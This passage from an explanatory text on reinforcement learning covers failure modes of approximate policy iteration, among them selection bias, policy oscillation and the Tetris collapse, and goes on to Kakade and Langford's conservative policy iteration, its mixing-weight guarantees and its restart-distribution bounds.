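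All of these results assume a known bound on the error in every state. Estimates from runs rarely come with such a bound, and their errors have at least three causes.

### States that the old policy rarely visits

A program usually evaluates a policy by running it, so most of the data come from states the policy visits often. The greedy switch treats the estimate for a rarely visited state like any other. If that estimate is too high, the new policy may go to that state at every opportunity.

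Bertsekas notes that the problem is worst when the system has little randomness of its own, because the runs then keep following the same paths. Restarting runs from varied states helps, if the operator can do it.

Random actions alone may not reach the missing states. Kakade and Langford describe a line of 50 states with a goal at the right end, where two of the three actions move left and one moves right. A policy that chooses uniformly at random takes more than 10¹⁵ decisions on average to get from the left end to the goal. Until it gets there, the data contain no evidence that moving right is worthwhile.

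### The highest of many noisy scores

Selection creates a bias even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose an operator tests 100 candidates that are all as good as the baseline, so their true scores are zero. Each estimated score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the winner appears to gain about 0.025. That is more than the 0.021 true score of the best policy in the toy app.

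The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 0.039 for 10,000. It can also hide a real improvement. If we add one candidate with a true score of 0.01 to the 100 worthless ones, it ranks first only about 8% of the time.

Greedy policy iteration makes such a selection in every state. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and their estimated values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The action with the highest estimate then appears to have an advantage of about 0.015. If this happens in every state and γ = 0.99, the gain predicted by the lemma is about 1.5, which is more than the whole value range, even though the true gain is zero.

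Scoring the chosen candidate on a fresh sample removes the bias. The errors in the first set of runs helped decide which candidate won, so the winner's error is likely to be positive. The errors in a second, independent set had no influence on the choice, so they average zero whichever candidate won. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's second score would average 0 instead of 0.025. The operator needs fresh runs only for the winner, but the final estimate is unbiased only if it excludes the first runs.

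The second set of runs is independent of the selection for only one decision. If the winner does badly on it and the operator uses the same runs to try the runner-up, then the third candidate, until one passes, the second set has become part of the selection. The larger sample size for N candidates also protects against selection, because it makes all N scores accurate simultaneously.

### Value functions that cannot represent the truth

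More data and fresh samples do not help if the formula for the values cannot fit all the states at once. When a program uses one adjustable number for several states, the number that fits best overall depends on which states the current policy visits. Changing the policy changes that number, which can in turn change which policy looks best.

*Approximate Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas, 2010) gives a two-state example. In a simplified version, example D, every run starts in state 1 and γ = 0.9. The action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and remains in state 1, while "go" gives no reward and leads to state 2. State 2 gives no reward and leads back to state 1. The program must estimate both values with a single parameter w, using w for state 1 and 2w for state 2.

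If the current policy stays, its value in state 1 is 1. The runs contain only state 1, so the best fit is w = 1, which gives state 2 an estimate of 2, while its true value is 0.9. Going appears to be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, against 1 for staying, so the program switches to "go". That policy earns nothing, so the best fit is w = 0. Staying then appears to be worth 0.1 and going 0, so the program switches back. It alternates forever between the best policy, with a value of 1, and the worst, with a value of 0. Each fit is exact in every state that its policy visits.

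Bertsekas explains such cycles by dividing the possible parameters into *greedy regions*, one for each policy. A policy's region contains all the parameters for which that policy is greedy. In example D, the boundary is at w = 1/9:

| Policy | Its greedy region | Its best fit | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | w below 1/9 | w = 1 | Go |
| Go | w above 1/9 | w = 0 | Stay |

The program stays at a policy only if that policy's best fit lies inside its own region. With exact values, only an optimal policy meets this condition, and with approximate values, possibly no policy does. Because there are finitely many policies and each one determines the next, the program eventually either settles on one policy or keeps cycling through several. This cycling is called *policy oscillation*. A problem can have several cycles, and which one the program enters depends on the starting policy.

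Capping the estimates at the largest possible value, 1, would stop the cycle in example D, because going would then appear to be worth only 0.9. But Bertsekas notes that methods using known limits on the values can still oscillate.

Many programs update the parameters in small steps, without waiting for a complete evaluation. Starting from w = 0.5 in example D, the greedy policy is "go", so w moves down towards 0. When w crosses 1/9, the greedy policy becomes "stay" and w turns back towards 1. If the steps get smaller over time, w settles at 1/9 while the policy keeps switching. Bertsekas calls this *chattering*. The value 1/9 is not the value of either policy, though someone watching only the parameter would think that learning had finished. Bertsekas recommends evaluating the policies produced along the way by simulation and choosing the most promising. Because this again selects from noisy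 scores, the chosen policy needs a fresh test.

### Settling on the worst policy

Even when policy iteration converges, it can converge to a bad policy. Young and Sutton (2020) constructed three small problems to show this in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. Each problem has one real decision, at the start. Going left leads through state B and then D, and going right through C and then E. There is no discounting, so values are sums of rewards. Going right always earns 2 in total, and going left earns 0.

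The program is given the transitions and rewards, but it has to use one estimated value for both B and E, and one for both C and D. While the policy goes left, the runs show the true values of B and D, and the program also uses D's value for C. While the policy goes right, the program uses E's value for B. The three problems differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path, which changes the true values of D and E.

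| True value of D | True value of E | Estimates while going left | Estimates while going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Left 0, right 1 | Left 3, right 2 | Switches forever |
| −1 | −1 | Left 0, right −1 | Left −1, right 2 | Keeps its first choice |
| −1 | 3 | Left 0, right −1 | Left 3, right 2 | Always ends up going left |

In the last problem, the program abandons the best policy even if it starts with it. The program can evaluate that policy without error in every state the policy visits. But to decide whether to change policies, it also needs a value for B, a state the policy never visits, and the value it uses is wrong.

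Bertsekas proved that grouping states this way prevents oscillation if the weights of the states within a group stay fixed. His result does not apply to the first problem, where the weights depend on how often the current policy visits each state and so change whenever the policy does.

Young and Sutton then ran three standard learning algorithms on the problems, 30 times each. Q-learning estimates action values and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The other two, both *actor-critic* methods, adjust the policy gradually using a separate estimate of the values. In the last problem, all three consistently learned to go left. In the first, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture. When the policy goes right half the time, the formulas for the estimates give both directions equal values. That policy earns an average of 1, although 2 is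 available.

Changing a policy in small steps can stop the oscillation, but it does not correct a wrong score. The single-step test would give the correct answer on all three problems, because it involves going right once and recording the total of 2. Young and Sutton similarly point out that policy-gradient methods based on complete observed returns avoid these failures, although their estimates are noisier.

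Neural networks that are too small can fail in the same way. Young and Sutton trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, on similar versions of the problems. With four hidden units, it learned to perform well on all three. With two, it usually ended with estimates that favoured the worse policy in the last problem, and in 7 of the 30 runs it gave both actions similar values and oscillated. But in the problem where the theory predicts that the first choice will persist, every run with the small network eventually found the better policy. The theory therefore identifies possible failures without reliably predicting what a particular network will do.

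### What happened in Tetris?

The best-known collapse of greedy policy iteration happened in Tetris, a video game in which the player places falling pieces on a board and scores by completing lines. In *Temporal Differences-Based Policy Iteration and Applications in Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas and Ioffe (1996) trained a program that estimated a board's value as a weighted sum of 22 features, including the heights of the columns. In each round, the program played a batch of games, fitted new weights and switched to the policy that was greedy under those weights.

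It improved quickly and then got worse. According to *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015), it completed roughly 4,500 lines per game after about six rounds, before its performance deteriorated. Later results showed how much better it could have played:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy iteration with 3 features, 1993 | About 40 |
| Policy iteration with 22 features, 1996 | About 4,500, then a decline |
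| Random search over the weights of the same 22 features, 2006–2009 | 300,000–900,000 |
| Policy iteration using a classifier, 2013 | 51 million |

The 1993 figure comes from Bertsekas's 2011 lecture slides, *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*. The random search is the *cross-entropy method*, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those that play best and samples new ones near them. It used the same features as the 1996 program and played more than a hundred times better, so good weights for those features existed and policy iteration had failed to find them.

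In *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2010) suggested that oscillation between poor policies was seriously holding the Tetris program back. His evidence was the gap between the two methods and the rise and fall of the scores in 1996. But in his 2010 survey he left the cause open, mentioning oscillation, the difficulty of Tetris itself, and the possibility that fitting values is a poor way to find good policies.

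*Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) had already raised doubts about the original result. It describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with 100 games per round, which reached about 4,000 lines per game for a wide range of settings. With the setting that makes the method equivalent to ordinary policy iteration, performance never rose, probably because the estimates were too noisy. A modified algorithm produced results like those of 1996, but the modification biased the updates and the algorithm was no longer a true form of policy iteration. If the 1996 program had a similar bias, its collapse is weaker evidence about policy iteration in general.

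Wagner tested the oscillation explanation directly in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (2011). Kakade had already shown that a single greedy switch is the limit of a gradient step as the step grows longer, and Wagner extended this to the whole sequence of switches in policy iteration. On this view, oscillation occurs when a random mixture of actions would be stable, but each greedy switch jumps past it to a deterministic policy. In Young and Sutton's first problem, for instance, greedy switches keep jumping past the half-and-half mixture.

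If this explanation is right, smaller or softer updates should help, and they did in Wagner's Tetris experiments. A policy that chose actions at random, but strongly favoured those with high estimates, avoided the collapse if it had a suitable amount of randomness. One version briefly scored about 50,000 after two rounds. In several runs, Wagner also saw signs of the structure that causes oscillation, but any oscillations were mostly temporary with well-chosen settings.

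The evidence for a different cause was that the equations the program solves to fit its weights quickly became *ill-conditioned*, meaning that tiny errors in the data could cause large errors in the weights. In one common version, the condition number, which is an upper bound on how much a relative error can grow, was typically above a billion by the time learning stalled. Gradient methods, which do not make greedy jumps, had the same problem and stalled too. Discount factors closer to 1 made both the conditioning and the scores worse.

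Wagner concluded that numerical instability, perhaps combined with too little exploration, was more likely than oscillation to be the main cause. Greedy and gradient methods shared the problem, which is good evidence that oscillation cannot explain all the poor results. But the experiments did not fix the numerical problem while keeping everything else the same, so they do not prove that it caused the collapse. Oscillation could also explain why softer policies helped.

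The 2013 result shows that policy iteration can play Tetris well. According to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019), the method estimated action values from simulated games and then searched for a policy that chose good actions. The researchers took its training boards from games played by another program, BCTS, and selected among them to get a more even range of heights. The method therefore did not need its current policy to reach the boards it learned from. How best to select those boards is still not well understood.

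## Why does mixing in the new policy guarantee an improvement?

In the toy walking app, switching fully to "always prompt" cuts the value from 0.425 to 0.225. If the app instead follows "always prompt" at one decision in six, chosen at random, and its baseline at the rest, the value rises to 0.433. Kakade and Langford proved that mixing in any candidate with a positive single-step score can improve on the baseline if the app follows the candidate rarely enough, and they showed how to calculate a safe frequency from the score.

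### The mixture policy

A *mixture policy* flips a biased coin before every decision. With probability α, the *mixing weight*, it takes its action from the candidate, and otherwise from the baseline. The flips are independent of each other and of the state, so the probability of action a in state s is

π_α(a|s) = (1 − α) · π(a|s) + α · π'(a|s).

A weight of 0 gives the baseline and a weight of 1 gives the candidate. The formula averages the two policies' action probabilities, not the actions themselves. If the baseline steers left around a tree and the candidate steers right, the mixture steers left or right, but never straight ahead.

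Write g(s) for the candidate's expected advantage in state s, Σ_a π'(a|s) · A_π(s, a). The baseline's own choices have an average advantage of zero in every state, so the mixture's expected advantage in s is α · g(s). The performance difference lemma then gives the exact gain:

η(π_α) − η(π) = α/(1 − γ) · average of g(s) over s from d_π_α.

The average is over the states that the mixture visits. When α is small, these are nearly the same as the baseline's states, so the average is close to the single-step score 𝔸. The gain is therefore

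α𝔸/(1 − γ) + a term of order α²,

where "of order α²" means that, for small α, the term is no larger than some constant times α². As Sandhu and Parr put it, the effect of an infinitesimal change of policy depends only on the states that the current policy visits.

In the toy app, mixing in "always prompt" with weight α gives a gain of exactly α(0.1 − 0.3α). The gain is positive for weights between 0 and 1/3 and largest at 1/6.

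### One deviation or two

At each decision, the mixture follows the candidate with probability α, so the effects of single candidate actions add up to an amount proportional to α. The single-step test measures these effects. It misses only the effects of combinations, such as taking a candidate action in a state that an earlier candidate action led to.

Every such combination needs at least two actions from the candidate, and the mixture follows the candidate at two given decisions with probability α². Halving α therefore halves the measured gain but cuts the unmeasured harm to about a quarter, so the gain must exceed the harm when α is small enough.

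Example A shows both terms. Its baseline always plays a, and its candidate always plays b, which has an advantage of +0.01 in state H and −0.05 in state F. Single b's in H contribute 0.01α/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1α. A second b straight after the first takes place in F, so its advantage is −0.05 instead of the +0.01 used in the test, a difference of −0.06. Such a pair can start at any decision, and the discount weights of the second b's add up to 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, so the pairs contribute 9 × (−0.06)α² = −0.54α². With α = 0.01, the gain from single b's is 0.001 and the loss from pairs is 0.000054.

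### The theorem and its proof

"Small enough" is not yet a number. Kakade and Langford's theorem gives one by bounding the gain for every weight between 0 and 1. Let M be the *largest expected advantage*, the greatest absolute value of g(s) over all states. Then

η(π_α) − η(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [𝔸 − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

The proof follows the coin flips through a run.

1. Consider decision t, counting from 0. The mixture has not yet followed the candidate with probability (1 − α)^t, so the chance that it has done so at least once is ρ_t = 1 − (1 − α)^t.
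2. In the runs where the coin has chosen the baseline every time so far, the baseline has made every decision. Because the flips do not depend on the state, the states at decision t in these runs have exactly the same distribution as under the baseline. Call the average of g over them x_t.
3. In the other runs, an earlier candidate action may have led anywhere. Call the average of g over their states y_t. We know only that x_t and y_t both lie between −M and M, so y_t is at most 2M below x_t.
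4. The average of g over all runs is (1 − ρ_t)x_t + ρ_t·y_t, which is at least x_t − 2Mρ_t.
5. The mixture follows the candidate at decision t with probability α, whatever the state. By the performance difference lemma, the total gain is the sum over t of γ^t · α times the average in step 4, which is at least α Σ γ^t x_t − 2αM Σ γ^t ρ_t.
6. The first sum is 𝔸/(1 − γ), by the definition of the score. The second is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)), which simplifies to αγ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))]. Substituting both gives the theorem.

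The penalty in step 5 includes the product of α, the probability of taking a candidate action now, and ρ_t, the probability of having taken at least one earlier. For small α, ρ_t is about αt, so the penalty is of order α², as the argument about pairs suggests.

The *Conservative Policy Iteration* slides derive almost the same bound by comparing state distributions. In any state, the absolute differences between the mixture's action probabilities and the baseline's add up to at most 2α. The slides cite a lemma showing that the absolute differences between the two policies' state distributions then add up to at most 2αγ/(1 − γ). Moving from one distribution to the other can therefore lower the average of g by at most 2αγM/(1 − γ).

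This bound is slightly weaker than Kakade and Langford's because its penalty has 1 − γ in the denominator instead of 1 − γ(1 − α). But the lemma applies to any two policies with similar action probabilities, so later methods could replace the mixing weight with a distance between policies.

### Can the bound be improved?

Kakade and Langford state that their bound is exact for every α in a two-state problem, which they do not describe. Example E is one such problem. Every run starts in H, and γ = 0.9. The baseline always plays a, and the candidate always plays b.

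| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| H | pays 0.5, stays in H | pays 0.6, leads to F |
| F | pays 0.5, stays in F | pays 0.4, stays in F |

The baseline's value is 0.5 in both states. Playing b once has an advantage of +0.01 in H and −0.01 in F, so 𝔸 and M are both 0.01. The first b moves the run to F permanently, so every later b has a negative advantage. In step 3 of the proof, x_t is therefore always M and y_t always −M. This is the worst case the proof allows, so the mixture's gain equals the bound for every weight. The gain is positive below α = 1/9 and negative above it, and a full switch to the new policy loses 0.08.

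So when 𝔸 equals M, no better bound is possible from these two numbers, γ and α alone. In other problems, the theorem can be far too cautious. The bound is positive only if

α < (1 − γ)𝔸 / [γ(2M − 𝔸)].

For "prompt only fresh users" in the toy app, this allows weights up to 0.082. But that candidate has a positive advantage in every state, so mixing it in improves on the baseline at every weight, including a full switch. The theorem's limit is lower because it depends only on the average of g and its largest absolute value. It allows for a loss of M at every candidate action after the first, even if no state has a negative advantage.

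At α = 1, the bound becomes (𝔸 − 2γM)/(1 − γ). Kakade and Langford point out that its penalty has the same form as the greedy loss limit 2γe/(1 − γ), with M in place of the largest value error e.

### A rule for choosing the weight

An operator may not know M, but advantages never exceed the largest reward R in size. If we replace M with R, γ in the numerator with 1, and 1 − γ(1 − α) with the smaller number 1 − γ, the penalty can only grow, so the result is still a valid bound:

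gain ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [𝔸 − 2αR/(1 − γ)].

The right side is a parabola in α. It is zero at α = 0 and at α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(2R), so its peak is halfway between them. This is Kakade and Langford's rule:

α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R).

At this weight, the penalty is half the score, so the bracket equals 𝔸/2. The factor in front is 𝔸/(4R), so the guaranteed gain is 𝔸²/(8R).

The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions, so α/(1 − γ) is the expected number of candidate actions within it. The rule sets this number to 𝔸/(4R), which is at most 1/4, so candidate actions are usually too far apart to affect each other much.

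It also means the weight can never exceed (1 − γ)/4, even for a candidate with the highest possible score. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.25%, the same limit Sandhu and Parr calculate from a similar theorem.

The guaranteed improvement depends on the square of the score, so it is tiny when the score is small. The earlier candidate earns 0.05 more than the baseline at every decision. Switching to it fully would gain 0.05, but the mixing rule guarantees a gain of only 0.0000031 when γ = 0.9 and a hundredth of that when γ = 0.99.

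### Example A under mixing

In example A, where a full switch lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.316, the gain from mixing, calculated in the same way as for example B, is

α(0.1 − 0.45α)/(1 + 0.9α).

Mixing in the new policy improves performance for weights α below 0.222, and the improvement is largest, at about 0.0051, near α = 0.106. With 𝔸 = 0.01 and M = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an improvement for weights below 0.0123.

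| Mixing weight α | True gain | Gain guaranteed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | +0.000025 | +0.000024 |
| 0.006 | +0.00058 | +0.00029 |
| 0.0123 | +0.0011 | about 0 |
| 0.106 | +0.0051 | none (the bound is −0.041) |
| 0.222 | about 0 | none (the bound is −0.126) |
| 1 | −0.184 | none (the bound is −0.800) |

The largest weight that helps is 18 times the largest that the theorem allows. Most of this gap comes from what happens after a b. The proof allows for a single b spoiling every later state, as it does in example E. In example A, however, the damage ends with the next decision, which always leads from F back to H.

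The simple rule is even more cautious. It sets α = 0.1 × 0.01/4 = 0.00025, so the new policy makes about one decision in 4,000, and it guarantees a gain of 0.01²/8 = 0.0000125. The true gain at that weight is twice as large, but only about half a percent of the best gain available from mixing. The rule falls so far short mainly because it replaces M = 0.05 with R = 1. Later results allow larger weights by using more information about the two policies.

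In the toy app, "always prompt" also has a score of 0.01, so the rule gives it the same weight. In a trial as large as the first HeartSteps study, the app would follow the candidate about twice.

Nobody could confirm such a small improvement by comparing whole runs of the two policies. By the inequality used earlier for that comparison, estimating the difference in value to within 0.0000125 would take about 56 billion runs of each policy. The single-step test can support the claim with far fewer runs because it measures the slope of the gain directly, and the theorem limits how quickly the curve can bend away from that slope.

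### A coin for each decision or a coin for each run

The guarantee depends on flipping the coin at every decision. Suppose instead that the operator flips it once at the start of each run and lets the chosen policy make every decision until the end. The expected value is then a weighted average of the two policies' values:

(1 − α) · η(π) + α · η(π').

If we choose randomly between the two policies once per run, using the candidate with probability α, the value changes linearly from the baseline's at α = 0 to the candidate's at α = 1. So if switching fully to the candidate would lower the value, any α above zero lowers it too. In example A with α = 0.1, choosing once per run lowers the value by 0.0184, while choosing again at every decision raises it by 0.0050.

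The two methods use the candidate equally often at any given decision, but they differ in how often one candidate action follows another. With a coin for each decision, a candidate action is followed by another with probability α. With a coin for each run, the next action also comes from the candidate, so every b in H leads to a b in F. The harm from pairs is then proportional to α, like the gain from single actions, so lowering α never reduces the harm relative to the gain.

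A company that releases a new version to 1% of its users and leaves them on it is in effect choosing a version at random once for each user. If one user's treatment does not affect another's, the average result over all users lies on a straight line between the old version's result and the new version's, and Kakade and Langford's theorem does not apply. This kind of release limits how much the company can lose, and the results of the 1% show what a full switch would do for everyone else, but it cannot turn a harmful candidate into an improvement.

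In example B, where b helps only if a second b follows, choosing randomly between the baseline and the candidate at every decision raises the value only when the candidate's weight α is above 2/3. Choosing once per run raises the value by 0.079α at every weight, because a run that uses the candidate always follows the first b with a second.

### When does the guarantee hold?

The theorem requires the true score to be positive, but an operator has only an estimate of it. If the true score is negative, every sufficiently small weight on the new policy makes the mixture worse than the baseline, as in example B. Kakade and Langford therefore subtract a margin of error from the estimate before applying their rule. If the true score is at least L > 0 with high probability, then the weight (1 − γ)L/(4R) gives a gain of at least L²/(8R) with the same probability.

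In example A, the 1.18 million runs calculated earlier give a margin of 0.005. If the estimate is 0.01, then L is 0.005, which halves the weight and quarters the guaranteed gain to 0.0000031.

Without this margin, the rule still guarantees an improvement under some overestimation. If Â is the estimate, the bound becomes Â/(4R) · (𝔸 − Â/2), which is positive as long as Â is less than twice the true score 𝔸.

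Errors are harder to control when the score comes from a fitted value function. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025), the theory behind cautious updates needs accurate values for essentially every state and action, which fitted functions do not provide. Eshwar and colleagues instead fit a function f that is provably no higher than the baseline's true action values. They then prove a bound for mixtures that has the familiar form: a term proportional to α minus a penalty proportional to α², plus a term for the error in f.

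But the bound measures the gain relative to f, because the baseline's true value is unknown. If f is well below that value, the mixture can satisfy the bound and still be worse than the baseline. To guarantee a gain over the baseline, an operator needs either a limit on how far f falls below the baseline's true value or a direct estimate of the score, such as the one from the single-step test.

**The environment must stay the same.** The proof uses the same rewards and transition probabilities for the test and the mixture. If an operator tests the walking app in summer and changes its policy in winter, the summer score may have the wrong sign. The starting distribution must also be the same. In example E, mixing in a little of the candidate raises the value of runs that start in H. Runs that start in F lose 0.1α at every weight, because b has a negative advantage in F and these runs never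 leave it.

The coin must also be independent of the state. An operator who allows the candidate to act only at quiet moments is testing a different candidate, one that copies the baseline at all other times. The operator can calculate this candidate's separate score from the stored runs of the same single-step test.

**The guarantee covers only expected value.** A small weight on the candidate makes its dangerous actions rare but does not rule them out. At α = 0.00025, a service that makes a million decisions a day would follow the candidate about 250 times a day. If some of the candidate's actions could cause serious harm, the operator needs a separate constraint that forbids those actions.

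### Candidates that plan several steps ahead

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that a better candidate does not always make a better mixture, even when all the values are exact.

An ordinary greedy candidate chooses the action that would be best if the baseline made every later decision. Its expected advantage over the baseline is non-negative in every state, so by the performance difference lemma, mixing it in at any weight cannot lower the value from any starting state. Efroni and colleagues had not found this stated explicitly before, although it appears in several well-known proofs.

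In each state, a *multi-step greedy* candidate finds the best plan for the next h decisions, assuming that the baseline takes over afterwards, and takes the plan's first action. Programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, use search to look ahead in a similar way. Switching fully to such a candidate is at least as good as the baseline in every state. But Efroni and colleagues proved that when h is 2 or more, for every smaller weight on the candidate there is some problem in which the mixture does worse than the baseline.

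Their example is a tightrope walker. The following version changes the rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9.

| State | Hesitant action | Confident action |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | pays 0.75, stays on the platform | pays 0.75, leads to the rope |
| Rope | pays 0.75, leads to a fall | pays 0.75, leads to the far side |

Once the agent reaches the far side, it receives a reward of 1 at every decision, while a fall gives a reward of 0. The baseline always hesitates, so it stays on the platform and has a value of 0.75. A candidate that plans two steps ahead walks confidently in both states and has a value of 0.9525.

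Under a mixture, the walker can step onto the rope confidently and then hesitate. With α = 0.1, the walker eventually leaves the platform and then falls nine times out of ten, so the value drops from 0.75 to 0.473. Any weight below 0.75 on the new policy does worse than the baseline. If reaching the far side were only slightly better than staying on the platform, relative to how bad a fall is, even a weight of 0.99 could do worse than the baseline.

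This is consistent with Kakade and Langford's theorem, because the candidate's single-step score is strongly negative, at −0.61. That score measures what happens when the walker steps onto the rope once and then returns to the hesitant baseline, which falls. Planning ahead produced a candidate that is good at finishing its own plans, but mixing it in with a small weight helps only if its actions are good when the baseline takes over afterwards.

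Efroni and colleagues also studied candidates with an adjustable planning range κ between 0 and 1. We can think of such a candidate as designed for a setting where, after each of its actions, it keeps control with probability κ and otherwise the baseline takes over permanently. At κ = 0 it is the ordinary greedy candidate, and at κ = 1 it is an optimal policy. The mixture is safe in every problem exactly when α is at least κ. When α is smaller, the mixture can be unsafe because it uses the candidate less often than the candidate was designed for.

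To fix this, the algorithm checks each action before mixing it in. In every state, it uses the multi-step action only if that action's ordinary action value is at least the current policy's value there. Otherwise, it uses the one-step greedy action. In the tightrope example, the walker would first learn to walk confidently on the rope while still hesitating on the platform. Once the walker is confident enough on the rope, stepping onto it also passes the check.

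Efroni and colleagues proved that this algorithm converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the algorithm can sample every state. If it always started from the platform, the hesitant baseline would never reach the rope, and the algorithm could not learn to cross it.

Another option is to take larger steps. Protopapas and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead*, study an update that raises the probabilities of actions with high multi-step values and penalizes moving away from the current policy. They prove that it converges to an optimal value if the steps are large enough. The required size depends on how far the current policy is from the multi-step greedy one. Larger steps bring the update closer to a full switch. Their theorem limits how far each round's policy can be from optimal but does not guarantee that every round improves on the last.

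## How good is the policy after many rounds of mixing?

Mixing in one candidate improves the baseline by a small guaranteed amount. For a larger gain, an operator can treat the mixture as the new baseline, find another candidate and repeat. This procedure is called *conservative policy iteration* (CPI). Kakade and Langford proved that, with high probability, the value rises in every round and the process stops after a limited number of rounds. How close the final policy is to optimal depends on where the runs start.

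### The full algorithm

CPI finds candidates with a *greedy policy chooser*. Given the current policy, the chooser must return a candidate whose single-step score is within a tolerance ε of the highest score any policy could have.

One way to build a chooser is to fit a function to the advantages and take the action with the highest fitted value. In each state, the candidate's action is then worse than the best action by at most twice the largest fitting error in that state, as in a greedy switch. If this largest error averages at most ε/2 over the states the current policy visits, the candidate's score is within ε of the best. Greedy policy iteration has a stricter requirement, because its guarantee depends on the largest error in any state.

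Each round of CPI has four steps.

1. Use the chooser to find a candidate.
2. Estimate the candidate's score to within ε/3 on fresh runs, to avoid selection bias. Call the estimate Â.
3. If  is below 2ε/3, stop and keep the current policy.
4. Otherwise, mix in the candidate with weight α = (1 − γ)(Â − ε/3)/(4R), and start the next round with the mixture as the current policy.

In a round that reaches step 4, Â is at least 2ε/3, so the true score is at least  − ε/3, which is at least ε/3. A mixture with this weight gains at least (Â − ε/3)²/(8R), by the single-round theorem, and therefore at least

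(ε/3)²/(8R) = ε²/(72R).

The value cannot rise above R, so there can be at most 72R²/ε² such rounds. With ε = 0.01 and R = 1, each round gains at least 0.0000014 and the limit is 720,000 rounds.

This limit does not depend on the number of states or on γ, but each round takes many runs. Suppose there are two actions, and the operator accepts a 5% chance that at least one estimate in the whole process is off by more than ε/3. By Hoeffding's inequality, step 2 then takes about 12.4 million runs per round, or about 9 trillion for all 720,000 rounds. This total does not include the runs needed to find the candidates.

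Rounds with high scores make much faster progress. If the estimated score is 0.1, the guaranteed gain is about 840 times the minimum. The process would need most of the 720,000 rounds only if scores stayed close to the stopping threshold throughout.

An operator may not know how good the chooser is, so Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, separates the two uses of ε. The operator picks a stopping parameter ρ, which replaces ε in steps 2 to 4 and in the limit on rounds. The chooser's actual error affects only the quality of the final policy.

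### What does stopping mean?

When CPI stops, the estimate is below 2ε/3, so the last candidate's true score is below ε. The chooser's candidates score within ε of the best, so every policy scores below 2ε. This means that mixing in a small amount of any policy would not raise the value quickly.

That does not make the policy nearly optimal. In example B, where b helps only if a second b follows, the best possible score against the baseline is exactly 0, so CPI would stop in the first round with a value of 0.5. Always playing b has a value of 0.579. b has a positive advantage in state G, but the baseline never visits G, so this advantage has no weight in the score.

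The performance difference lemma shows how large the remaining gap can be. Let D be the real starting distribution and μ the distribution from which the test runs start. Let d*(s) be the share of time an optimal policy spends in state s when started from D, and d_π(s) the share the final policy π spends there when started from μ.

1. By the lemma, the gap between the optimal value and π's value, both from D, is 1/(1 − γ) times the optimal policy's average advantage over π, weighted by d*.
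2. In each state, that advantage is at most the advantage of the best action, max_a A_π(s, a). The gap is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d*(s) · max_a A_π(s, a).
3. The highest possible score is Σ d_π(s) · max_a A_π(s, a), which is the same sum with different weights. It is below 2ε when CPI stops.
4. The best action's advantage is never negative. Changing the weights from d_π to d* can therefore multiply the sum by at most the largest ratio between them.

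This gives Kakade and Langford's bound on the final policy:

gap < 2ε/(1 − γ) · max over s of d*(s)/d_π(s).

The last factor, the *mismatch factor*, is large when an optimal policy spends much of its time in states that the final policy rarely visits. It is infinite when the final policy never visits one of those states, as in example B.

### Why start runs from other states?

An operator cannot calculate this mismatch factor in advance, because it depends on the final policy. But the first decision of every run has a weight of 1 − γ in the state distribution, and its state comes from μ. So d_π(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), whatever the policy, and

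gap < 2ε/(1 − γ)² · max over s of d*(s)/μ(s).

The operator may be able to choose μ. A *restart distribution* is a distribution of states from which the operator can start runs at will, for example in a simulator. Spreading it over many states keeps the mismatch finite.

In example B, suppose half the runs start in H and half in G. The baseline now spends 5% of its discounted time in G, where b has an advantage of 0.05, so a candidate that plays b only in G scores 0.0025. Mixing in such candidates gradually makes G more valuable. Once the policy plays b in G more than two-thirds of the time, b also has a positive advantage in H, and CPI can find the better plan.

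Just before b becomes worthwhile in H, the best possible score falls to 0.0008. Even if the chooser always found the best candidate, the tolerance ε would have to be about 0.0008 to keep CPI from stopping too early. With that tolerance, the limit on rounds is about 112 million.

The best restart distribution matches how often an optimal policy visits each state, which makes the ratio d*/μ equal to 1 everywhere. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of the states such a policy visits, and Scherrer expects that a good domain expert could estimate them. Without such knowledge, the operator can spread the runs evenly over n states, but the ratio can then be as large as n. The mismatch factor can therefore depend on the number of states, even though the limit on rounds does not.

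Even with a perfect match, the bound on the gap is 2 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, which is larger than the whole value range if R = 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require ε = 0.0005 and up to 288 million rounds.

### Improvement from the restart distribution only

Each round's guarantee covers only the average value from μ, so the results for real users, who start from D, may get worse.

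Suppose the chooser in example B makes a small mistake and returns a candidate that always plays b in G but also plays b one time in twenty in H. Its score is still positive from the half-and-half restart distribution, at +0.0011, but it is −0.0015 from the real start in H. Giving this candidate a small weight in the mixture therefore improves the average over the restart distribution but makes real runs worse on average.

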